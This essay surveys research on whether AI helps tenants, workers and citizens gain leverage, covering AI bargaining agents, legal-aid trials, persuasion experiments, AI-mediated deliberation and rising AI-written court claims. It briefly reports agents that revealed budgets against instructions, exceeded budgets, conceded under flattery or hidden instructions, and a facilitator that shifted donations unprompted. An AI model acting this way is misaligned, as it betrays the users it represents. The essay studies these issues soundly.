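AI can sometimes solve the free-rider problem outright. Suppose it cuts the cost of suing the phone company from $20,000 to $50. One customer would gain by suing alone, and the other 999 would get their refunds for nothing. If the cost falls only to $2,000, no selfish customer will sue alone, but an organiser needs just $2 from each of the 1,000 customers, and a few generous people could cover the full cost.

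Easier coordination should also help large groups more than small ones, because 10,000 tenants could never settle a common position over the phone as five manufacturers could. This supports the claim that AI strengthens those who check power, although, as Kulveit argues, AI may also help each manufacturer coordinate its own departments.

However, much of the burden of collective action isn't paperwork. A striker loses wages and may lose her job, and a chatbot reduces neither the loss nor the risk. Software could collect pledges to strike that take effect only if at least 600 of 1,000 workers sign, so nobody has to walk out alone. But a worker who expects 700 signatures can decline to sign, keep earning during the strike and still get any pay rise the strike wins.

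If 10,000 freelance translators worked for a few large agencies, AI could find them, compare what the agencies pay them and draft a joint demand for higher rates within a day. But each translator would be tempted to take the jobs the others refused. The agreement might also be illegal. As Alexander explains, American unions and farm cooperatives can bargain together because lawmakers exempted them from competition law, but self-employed people who fix a common price may not be exempt. The translators could campaign for an exemption, and AI would help them write to every member of Congress. But if the agencies can get acceptable translations from software, even a united and legal strike would cost them little.

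## Experiments in which AI bargains, argues or gives legal help

Companies already sell AI agents that deal with other people on a user's behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) cites Pine AI, which disputes bills and cancels subscriptions over the phone, and 11x.ai, whose agents approach potential customers for sales staff. A consumer's agent may therefore soon haggle with a company's agent, and the price could depend on which one bargains better.

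Researchers can test whether better AI models lead to better deals by randomly assigning bargainers better or worse models and comparing the deals they reach. Such experiments mostly measure bargaining skill, because the researchers usually decide what each side gets if there is no deal.

### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI bargaining with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office agreed to let AI agents buy and sell for them for a week. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each employee got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In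 total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The company ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. The employees learned about this only after they filled in a survey on the results.

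Opus got better terms whether it was buying or selling. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each advantage was 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was, with the same buyer and seller both times. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

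These estimates imply that if both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the price hardly moves. The seller's upgrade adds $2.68 and the buyer's takes off $2.45, so the item costs 23 cents more. On price, then, Opus gave people an advantage mainly because the other side had Haiku. Both sides might still gain from the extra deals that a better model finds.

The employees barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Some writers call unequal access to good agents agentic inequality. It may be hard to correct if the people who lose by it can't tell, because people who think they got a fair price have no reason to complain or look for a better agent.

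The experiment has several limits. The volunteers worked for the company that makes the models, and they had no urgent need to sell items such as a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic estimated the price differences from completed deals, so its estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. The employees exchanged goods only in a market where everyone had Opus, so all the deals between a strong and a weak model were hypothetical, although the employees did not know that when they rated them.

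### Why the simulated markets disagree

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated bargaining over electronics, vehicles and houses. One model played a buyer with a budget, and another played a seller who knew the wholesale cost. When the seller had a strong model, buyers with weaker models paid roughly 2% more than buyers who also had the strong model. Sellers with weaker models took in 9.5% less on average. The comparison uses only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and the models are now old.

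The choice of model mattered much more for sellers than for buyers. When GPT-3.5 was selling, switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, switching the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. If real shops worked like this, a company would gain more from a better model than its customers would, since customers are mostly buyers. Anthropic's market had no such gap between sellers and buyers, possibly because second-hand goods have no official retail price for a seller to defend.

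Weaker models also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above its buyer's budget in almost 12% of cases. Many buyers' agents revealed their budgets despite instructions to avoid it, and some sellers' agents then raised their prices towards them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* describes how, more generally, the person on the other side can flatter an agent or invent a deadline to get information or concessions that its user never authorised.

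Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a supplier over a quantity of goods and a payment, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The three companies' oldest models in the test accepted, or got the other side to accept, a loss-making contract in an average of 19% of negotiations. The companies' best models never did so when bargaining against copies of themselves.

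An AI that avoids losses can still get a poor share of the profit. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the stronger model did better in either role. The buyer got 52% of the joint profit when it used GPT-5.2 and 35% when the seller did. This agrees with Anthropic's result. But when the best models from different companies bargained with each other, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the profit as a seller, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. A supplier that chose Qwen3-Max for its high capability would have given up most of the profit.

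The results conflict partly because "stronger" means different things across the experiments. Anthropic compared a large and a small model from one company, which may have trained them to bargain in similar ways. Models from different companies also differ in how readily they concede, and this can affect the outcome more than differences in general ability.

Concessions may do little harm when every agent makes them. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and language models then played the same game. In the version with three colours, groups of AI agents achieved 62% of the possible gains and groups of people 59%. The AI agents mostly made generous offers that the other agents accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often. No group mixed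 people and models, so the study does not show how a generous agent fares against a hard bargainer, though Qwen3-Max's results as a seller suggest that it loses.

Opening offers seem to explain much of the difference in results. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82–92% of the profit, whereas Qwen3-Max, when selling, tended to reply with a price slightly above its costs. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise found that final agreements depended heavily on opening offers. In Anthropic's market, Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 and sold it for $35. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

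People with cheap models could therefore recover some of the difference by telling their agents to start high. Information about the other side may help less than bargaining theory suggests. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents that correctly understood what the other side valued did not reliably get better deals.

Results also depend on who gives the instructions. In a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, which Qian and colleagues summarise, people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated on their behalf. Outcomes varied more than when people negotiated directly. Giving everyone the same model may therefore leave large differences between users. Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions after accounting for asking prices, but it tested only one kind of instruction in a small group.

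### Who can afford to wait

In the supply-chain experiment, the cost of delay affected the split of profit more than the choice of model did. The instructions told both agents how fast each side's profit would shrink with every round of delay. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67% of the profit when the buyer's profit shrank much more slowly than the seller's, and about 26% when the reverse was true. That difference of roughly 40 percentage points is more than twice the 17 points that depended on which side had the better model.

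A tenant without heating cannot wait as long as her landlord can, and a better AI agent does not change that. She could tell it to bargain as if she could wait all winter. Liang and Xu found that when delay was moderately costly, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions overstated how long their side could wait. But Liang and Xu presented this false patience to the other agent as fact. A real landlord may know that the tenant is cold, and an employer can often find out how much money is in the strike fund.

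Liang and Xu also set both outside options to zero, so neither side got anything without a deal. This is a sensible way to isolate bargaining skill, but it leaves out firms that can do without their workers. None of these simulations varies how much one side needs the other, so they can't show how much a good agent would help someone the other side no longer needs.

### Legal work with and without AI

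With a court behind it, a better legal letter could turn into leverage more easily than a better offer for a bicycle.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, or with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources first. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The gains were particularly large for drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints, which a tenant or an underpaid worker might also need. However, o1-preview introduced some invented material into the students' work, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as much as work done without AI.

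In an earlier trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave law students GPT-4. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. Where quality did improve, the weakest students improved most. This resembles the contest model, in which a fixed amount of help favours the weaker side. But fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time, so a large law firm would save that time on every lawyer it employs.

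Lawyers for poor clients seem to benefit too. In a field study of legal-aid staff, *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), Chien and Kim gave 91 people access to paid AI tools for up to two months. About 90% said they had become more productive. Staff randomly assigned extra support reported better results, which suggests that access alone does not bring the full benefit. The study relied on users' own judgements of their productivity and did not establish whether their clients won more cases.

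Everyone in these studies had legal training or worked in legal services, so they had some chance of noticing when a chatbot cited a nonexistent law. A tenant without a lawyer may not notice until the landlord's lawyer points it out. The US federal court records discussed earlier are less encouraging than the trials, since complaints that were probably AI-written succeeded no more often than others. The two findings are compatible, because AI may improve a document without improving the facts of the case, and people who use it may bring weaker cases. A trial could separate these explanations by offering legal AI to a random half of tenants facing eviction and counting how many in each half kept their homes.

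### Persuasion when both sides can buy it

Campaign groups and unions often need to persuade voters, customers or other people who can put pressure on someone else. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again.

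The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

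The advantage came mostly from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI about 12. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A campaign group that checks its facts can therefore expect to be no more persuasive than an opponent that doesn't.

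The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor AI had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading may not matter to a campaign that needs support on a single day, as in a strike ballot, but a campaign that has to keep up pressure on a company for a year would need to have the conversation repeatedly.

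For a small group without professional canvassers, this is still a large gain in capability. But its opponent can buy the same model, and no participant in the experiment heard from AI on both sides of an issue. The results give some clues about what would happen, since persuasion rose more slowly as the number of claims grew. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with about 4 more points, and another 25 would add only about 2 if the pattern continued. A developer with a huge budget might therefore be only slightly more convincing in a single conversation than a tenants' group with an ordinary subscription.

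The developer's money would be more useful for reaching people. It could pay for a hundred times as many conversations, advertise them and repeat them before the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. They also point out that few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about policy. A union may have an advantage because its members already know one another. The experiment used only strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may not outdo persuaders whom people know and trust.

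Even if everyone had equal access to the best models, the companies that supply them would still hold power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a supplier could favour one side in a dispute by deciding which positions its models will argue for. For example, if a model wrote the developer's case for a demolition but refused to help organise a rent strike, the tenants would be worse off even if both sides paid the same price.

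### When the other side can refuse to take part

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. The sellers' agents answered every offer, and the survey participants earned about £12 an hour to read the arguments. Outside the laboratory, a company can refuse to deal with an agent. Pattison and colleagues report that Amazon and WhatsApp have added terms restricting automated access, and that a senior manager at X threatened to ban users who experimented with some kinds of it. A phone company could also tell its staff to hang up on agents that dispute bills.

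Companies can also adapt over months, while Anthropic's market lasted a week. If enough customers used agents that haggled well, a shop could raise its list prices or stop negotiating. Anthropic expects that businesses might learn to compete for the attention of AI agents, or trick them with hidden instructions. A laboratory trial could include some of these responses, but researchers would have to guess what companies would do.

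Suppose Haiku represents a tenant and Opus her landlord. If the experiments are right, she will pay somewhat more than she needed to and think the rent is fair. If she used Opus instead, she might get the rent down a little. But if five other people want the flat, the landlord can ignore her offer and let it to one of them.

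## Experiments and trials of AI in public deliberation

Members of a group have to agree on what they want before they can put pressure on anyone. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents discuss a public question and make recommendations, help people agree, but they are slow and expensive, and confident speakers can dominate them. Researchers have therefore tried using AI as the mediator. Their experiments mostly measure whether people come to agree. Evidence of whether anybody then acts on the agreement has to come from what governments have done with the results of such exercises.

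### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind named their AI mediator after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people debating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. A typical group had five members, who interacted only with the mediator. They might discuss, for example, whether to lower the voting age to 16.

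1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts many possible statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election based on these predictions selects the ones to show the group.
4. The members rank those statements themselves, and a vote picks the winner.
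5. Each member privately criticises the winner. The first model writes new versions that take account of the criticisms, and the members vote again.
6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time.

To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to mediate, with a possible bonus for writing statements the others liked. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs with a little training, so a professional might have beaten the AI. The AI's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds.

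The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, which grew by about eight points on average. In a group split three to two, one person changing sides widens the gap by 40 points, so the average gain equals one person changing sides in one group out of five. People who only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, moved no closer together.

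Minority views made up 29% of opinions on average but had a weight of about 36% in the machine's revised statements. Majorities still gained supporters somewhat more often than minorities did.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly was an experiment, so no minister had to respond. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the machine looks for common ground, meaning claims people accept for the purposes of the conversation but may not deeply believe. Such claims may be enough to start drafting a policy, but people are unlikely to strike in support of them.

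### What later experiments found

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people, in groups of three, to discuss for five minutes how to divide donations among charities. Their answers determined where $7,200 went. In most of the discussions, an AI facilitator joined the chat to summarise or ask questions. It did not significantly increase agreement, but most groups agreed so closely anyway that there was little room for improvement. This result does not contradict the earlier one, because Parisi and colleagues used general-purpose models in a live chat, while the earlier result came from a system trained for the task.

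Participants nevertheless preferred having the AI, often because they felt it included everyone, but the three people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than without it. In one version, Google's Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. People's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that they had influence. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a similar gap in a UK survey experiment, where descriptions of efficient AI in public services raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control.

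Minorities may also do worse when a government simply collects opinions and asks a chatbot to summarise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions and found that their summaries systematically under-represented minority views. The extent is uncertain because the scores came from a rating model that agreed only moderately with human raters. The Habermas Machine may have avoided the problem because dissenters could criticise the first draft.

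According to *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people who saw little benefit in AI were less willing to take part in a deliberation run by AI than in one run by humans. If a government used an AI mediator to consult the public about AI, many sceptics could therefore decline to take part.

### Who controls the mediator

The AI facilitators in the charity experiment also changed where the money went. Groups with a facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points less than groups without one, depending on the facilitator's instructions. Nobody had told the AI to do this. Parisi and colleagues suspect that it gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them, though they call this part of their analysis exploratory. In a $100 million city budget, a shift of 5.5 points would move $5.5 million, and the participants might well be satisfied anyway.

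Tessler and colleagues looked for a similar problem and found no evidence that slanted statements explained the changes in opinion. This is reassuring about accidental bias in a system whose designers wanted it to be fair, but an operator with a stake in the result could slant the statements deliberately. Suppose a group would be equally happy with "the factory must halve its emissions by 2030" and "the factory must cut its emissions as soon as practicable". An operator who favoured the factory could show them only the second. The members would vote freely, but without knowing that they could have had a deadline. The criticism stage gives some protection, because a member can ask for a date. Outsiders could also check for bias if the operator published every opinion and every draft.

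A ministry could also use the model that predicts people's rankings to find which wording of an unpopular decision would provoke the fewest objections, without holding a deliberation.

### How Polis finds agreement between divided groups

In Polis, an older tool, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that all the groups support, so it doesn't need to write any text itself. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis, which maps a disagreement, with the Habermas Machine, which produces a single text.

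Suppose 1,000 residents discuss traffic and Polis finds two groups, one of 700 and one of 300. Banning cars from the centre has the support of 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one, or about 70% of everyone. Running more evening buses has the support of 65% of each group. An ordinary vote would put the ban first. Polis's measure of agreement between groups essentially multiplies the groups' percentages, so it puts the buses well ahead, with a score of about 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65) to the ban's 0.10 (0.95 × 0.10).

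This makes the result harder to sway by flooding the vote with like-minded people. If another 2,000 people join and vote exactly like the large group, overall support for the ban rises to about 87%, but the ban's score stays the same. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* recommends such tools to the US Congress partly for this reason, since a campaign would have to fake people who disagree with one another rather than just many who agree.

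However, the same rule gives each group something close to a veto. If workers want to stop software from dismissing people and managers want to keep using it, the workers' demand will score badly however many of them support it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports similar complaints about the Habermas Machine, including Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Unions and campaign groups mostly want things that the other side opposes, so a tool that searches for what both sides accept will tend to leave those things out.

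Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a process that volunteer programmers in Taiwan built at a minister's invitation after students occupied the parliament in 2014. In 2015, participants discussed how to regulate Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company formed separate groups, but both wanted passengers to have insurance and drivers to follow fair rules. The government was not bound by the result, but in 2016 it legalised app-based taxis with licensed and insured drivers. It already wanted to settle the dispute and had the power to fine Uber, so the participants helped a willing government rather than forcing an unwilling one to act.

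A county in Kentucky tried something similar in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green used Polis to suggest and vote on ideas for the area's next 25 years, and Google's AI helped summarise the ideas. Local leaders set the question and remained free to choose among the answers.

### What California did with the answers

Engaged California, a state programme modelled on Taiwan's, has published more about its results. People contribute through an online platform, and the state's Office of Data and Innovation analyses what they write. Its three rounds show what a government does with the answers, regardless of which software sorts them.

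| Round | Who chose the topic | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | State officials | More than 900 people affected by the fires | 19 recommendations |
| Government efficiency, 2025 | The governor | More than 1,450 of 247,000 state employees | More than 2,500 ideas |
| AI, 2026 | State officials | More than 2,700 Californians | Three leading themes |

The state did not have to act on any of these results. Officials also controlled the agenda. They had planned to begin with social media rules for young people, but a columnist at democracy.community writes that they switched to the fires a few weeks before the launch. That was a sensible response to a disaster, but residents had no say in it.

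The fire round seems the most likely to have affected decisions. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an article by people involved in the programme, says the residents' plan is shaping decisions about burying power lines, fire-resistant rebuilding and faster permits. Weinberg's *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (2025) is also favourable, but he writes for Carnegie California, a partner in the programme. Neither examines whether officials would have made the same decisions without the plan, and burying power lines is an obvious response to a fire.

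In the second round, the state asked its employees how to make their work more efficient. According to QOSHE's *Good news* (2026), it is acting on some of their suggestions. Many of the suggestions were probably useful, but a union might have asked employees about pay first.

The AI round was the most relevant to gradual disempowerment. It began with an eight-week questionnaire about AI's effects on work and the economy, followed by small group discussions. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) quotes an order from Governor Gavin Newsom that told state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable". An agency could comply while using very few of the findings if it judged the rest impracticable.

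The timing weakened the exercise further. Newsom released the findings on 13 October (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026), after the end-of-September deadline for him to sign or veto the year's bills (Jefferson Public Radio, *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed*, 2026). By then he had decided on several AI bills that unions wanted. *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed limits on the use of AI to dismiss and monitor workers but gave unions only part of what they had asked for. According to Government Technology, the office running the programme had planned to publish in September. Officials may have seen the answers before publication, but voters could not hold Newsom to a report they had not read, and he leaves office in January 2027.

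Participation was also low, at fewer than one Californian in 10,000. A likely reason, given in *Habermolt*, is that participants still have to read, write and come back, even when AI saves the mediator's time.

### Whether officials pay a price for ignoring the result

Supporters of these tools can answer that a deliberation can matter without being binding. Governments often excuse inaction by saying the public is divided. If Uber's supporters and opponents both want insured drivers, a minister who refuses to require insurance loses that excuse and may lose votes on both sides.

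This argument is good when the agreement is specific and voters know about it. The California report's leading themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. A governor could claim to honour all three by pointing to almost any AI law, including existing ones. If the participants had agreed that an employer must pay a year's wages to anyone it replaces with software, it would be clear whether the governor had made that law.

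Older assemblies without AI suggest that even specific proposals may not be enough. In 2020 a French assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. This evidently did not prevent his re-election in 2022, though he might have won for other reasons. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly's proposals on abortion led to a referendum in 2018. The assembly influenced the question put to voters, and their vote gave the result legal force by changing the constitution.

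The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), a milder remedy, would make Engaged California permanent and require the state to report each year on what had happened to the previous year's deliberations. The reports would make it easier to embarrass officials who did nothing, although legislative leaders and a member of the governor's cabinet would still choose the topics. The Assembly passed the bill in May 2026 with 72 votes in favour, and it went to a Senate committee in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Office of Data and Innovation* (2026). The Assembly's analysis listed no opponents, perhaps because everyone liked the idea, but a bill that gave residents real power over agencies or AI companies would probably have met some opposition.

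The tools may be more useful to groups that already have some leverage. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that builds software for collecting public opinion, won a seat in parliament in 2025, so it can use what it learns when it votes. A union could use the Habermas Machine to find out which demands its members share before it holds a strike ballot. This would save weeks of meetings, and the employer would have to take the result seriously if a strike would cost it money.

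## Official records of AI-written claims, complaints and lawsuits

A court has to rule on a valid claim, and a British council has to answer a freedom of information request, whereas no minister has to act on what citizens conclude in a deliberation. Duties like these give even one person acting alone some leverage, because the authority must spend time and money on the case. A chatbot that helps someone file a claim could therefore give them leverage fairly directly. Courts and agencies also count the claims they receive, and some publish how the claims ended.

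### Why people don't claim what they are owed

If a woman's disability benefit stops after a medical review and she thinks the decision was wrong, she has to find out that she can appeal, collect letters from her doctors, meet a deadline and explain her illness to another stranger. Researchers call these demands administrative burden and divide them into learning costs (finding out the rules), compliance costs (filling in forms and gathering evidence) and psychological costs (the stress of dealing with the office). Any of these can lead people with good cases to give up.

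*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes how AI could lower all three. A chatbot can explain the rules in plain language, compare them with the woman's circumstances and draft her appeal. More autonomous systems could track the deadline and fetch the documents. AI could also keep a record of her history and ask the office for updates, which would spare her some stress.

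Lower burdens tend to bring more requests. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. However, some governments tolerate burdens, or even maintain them on purpose, because the burdens keep claims down. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helped everyone entitled to a benefit to claim it, the government would have to find more money or make the benefit less generous.

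### The search for flooded services

Schmitz and colleagues use the term agentic flooding for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service that is due to AI use and strains the service. To look for examples, they had an AI model with web search suggest services that might be affected. The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and justice, and produced 2,288 candidates. A candidate qualified only if it met three conditions:

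- AI could plausibly make requests to the service cheaper.
- There was evidence that requests had changed.
- Officials or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

AI models gathered the evidence and a researcher checked it, and 84 cases from 11 countries qualified. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Officials attributed the change to AI in 69% of the cases. In 87%, AI had made legal-sounding text easy to produce, and people mostly handled the rest of the process themselves.

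Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some increases began before ChatGPT existed. The search probably missed many cases, since officials can recognise a chatbot's prose but not a short form that a chatbot helped fill in.

Officials also have a motive to blame AI for a backlog, because understaffing would reflect worse on their office. Backlogs can grow without a large rise in complaints. According to ITPro's *ICO admits it's too slow dealing with complaints*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, responded to 88% of complaints within 90 days in late 2023 but to only 12% a year later, although quarterly complaints had risen by only 746, to just over 10,000.

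### Lawsuits without a lawyer in US federal courts

The fullest court figures come from the United States. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without a lawyer accounted for about 11% of cases for nearly two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed.

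Self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, while self-represented defendants became slightly rarer. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work of filing is giving a clear account of the facts. There was almost no growth in patent and securities cases, which need more expertise.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints filed from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Some of the flagged complaints came from lawyers, and the sample probably contained too few complaints from people without a lawyer.

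Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy's study can't prove AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy accept that they have not identified a causal effect, because everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Still, a sudden rise in nearly every state, mostly in cases where drafting is the main obstacle, is hard to explain without AI. AI probably contributed a good deal, though nobody knows how much.

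The table shows how self-represented cases ended, counting only those that ended within 180 days.

| Result | Before late 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The percentages changed little, but the number of cases roughly doubled. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 by mid-2025, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. If a settlement counts as a success, more lawsuits brought more successes, along with many more failures. The records do not show what the plaintiffs received, and some may have settled for very little. Levy, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, thinks it is unclear whether people have gained more access to justice, because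 outright wins are still rare.

Judges may dismiss AI-written complaints somewhat more often than others. *The New Pro Se* found that they dismissed 61.1% of the complaints it flagged as probably AI-written and 53.6% of the rest, though the gap may only reflect weaker cases. The flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared in the records before (79% against 70%), so a few habitual litigants can't explain the pattern.

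The poorest plaintiffs seem to have gained less than others. Courts waive the filing fee for people who cannot afford it, and the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The total number of self-represented cases grew so much that the number with a waiver must still have risen by roughly 30%, but the number without one rose by about 70%.

The other side also filed more. Shah and Levy counted the entries in each case's official log, such as motions, replies and orders. By mid-2025, the number of entries in a case's first 180 days had risen by 38% in self-represented cases and by 23% in cases with lawyers, who can also use AI. Cases took no longer to finish. However, only Congress can add federal judges, and current guidance forbids judges from using AI to draft opinions, so the courts may not be able to absorb this growth for long.

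Shah and Levy also worry about lawsuits against the government. A plaintiff can now write a complaint for almost nothing, while an agency still needs staff to answer it. This gives plaintiffs some leverage, but an agency overwhelmed by weak claims may take longer to settle the good ones.

### Benefit claims in Germany and tribunal claims in Britain

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, and most claimants pay no court fees. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely attributed the rise to AI. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

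Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances had improved. But more people can win even if the average claim gets weaker. Suppose a court used to receive 1,000 claims and uphold 300 of them. If it now receives 1,550, more people win as long as it upholds more than about 19%. The new claimants may also include people with good cases who would once have accepted a wrong decision because appealing was too hard.

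Claims to British employment tribunals have risen similarly. According to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), the Guardian reported in November 2026 that individual workers had brought 14,000 new claims between April and June, 28% more than a year earlier. The tribunals finished fewer cases than in the same months of 2025, and 70,000 were still open at the end of June. The figures don't show how many of the new claims involved AI or how many will succeed. A worker who has lost her job may need compensation before the tribunal hears her case.

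A worker who brings a claim may gain some leverage before the tribunal rules on it. The founder of a technology company told the Guardian that he expected to spend about £30,000 defending the dismissal of one employee. "Everyone's got a free lawyer now," he said. Each side in a British tribunal usually pays its own costs, so an employer facing that bill would save money by settling for £10,000, even if it was certain to win. This helps a worker with a bad case as much as one with a good case. It might also not last, because employers could refuse to settle to discourage other claims, or use AI to defend claims for much less than £30,000.

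Other British figures are less dramatic than the headlines. Transport for London received 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous record. Complaints seem to have grown more in length than in number. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said a typical complaint to a council had grown from about two pages to about 20. Chatbots often cite foreign or invented law, which council staff still have to read.

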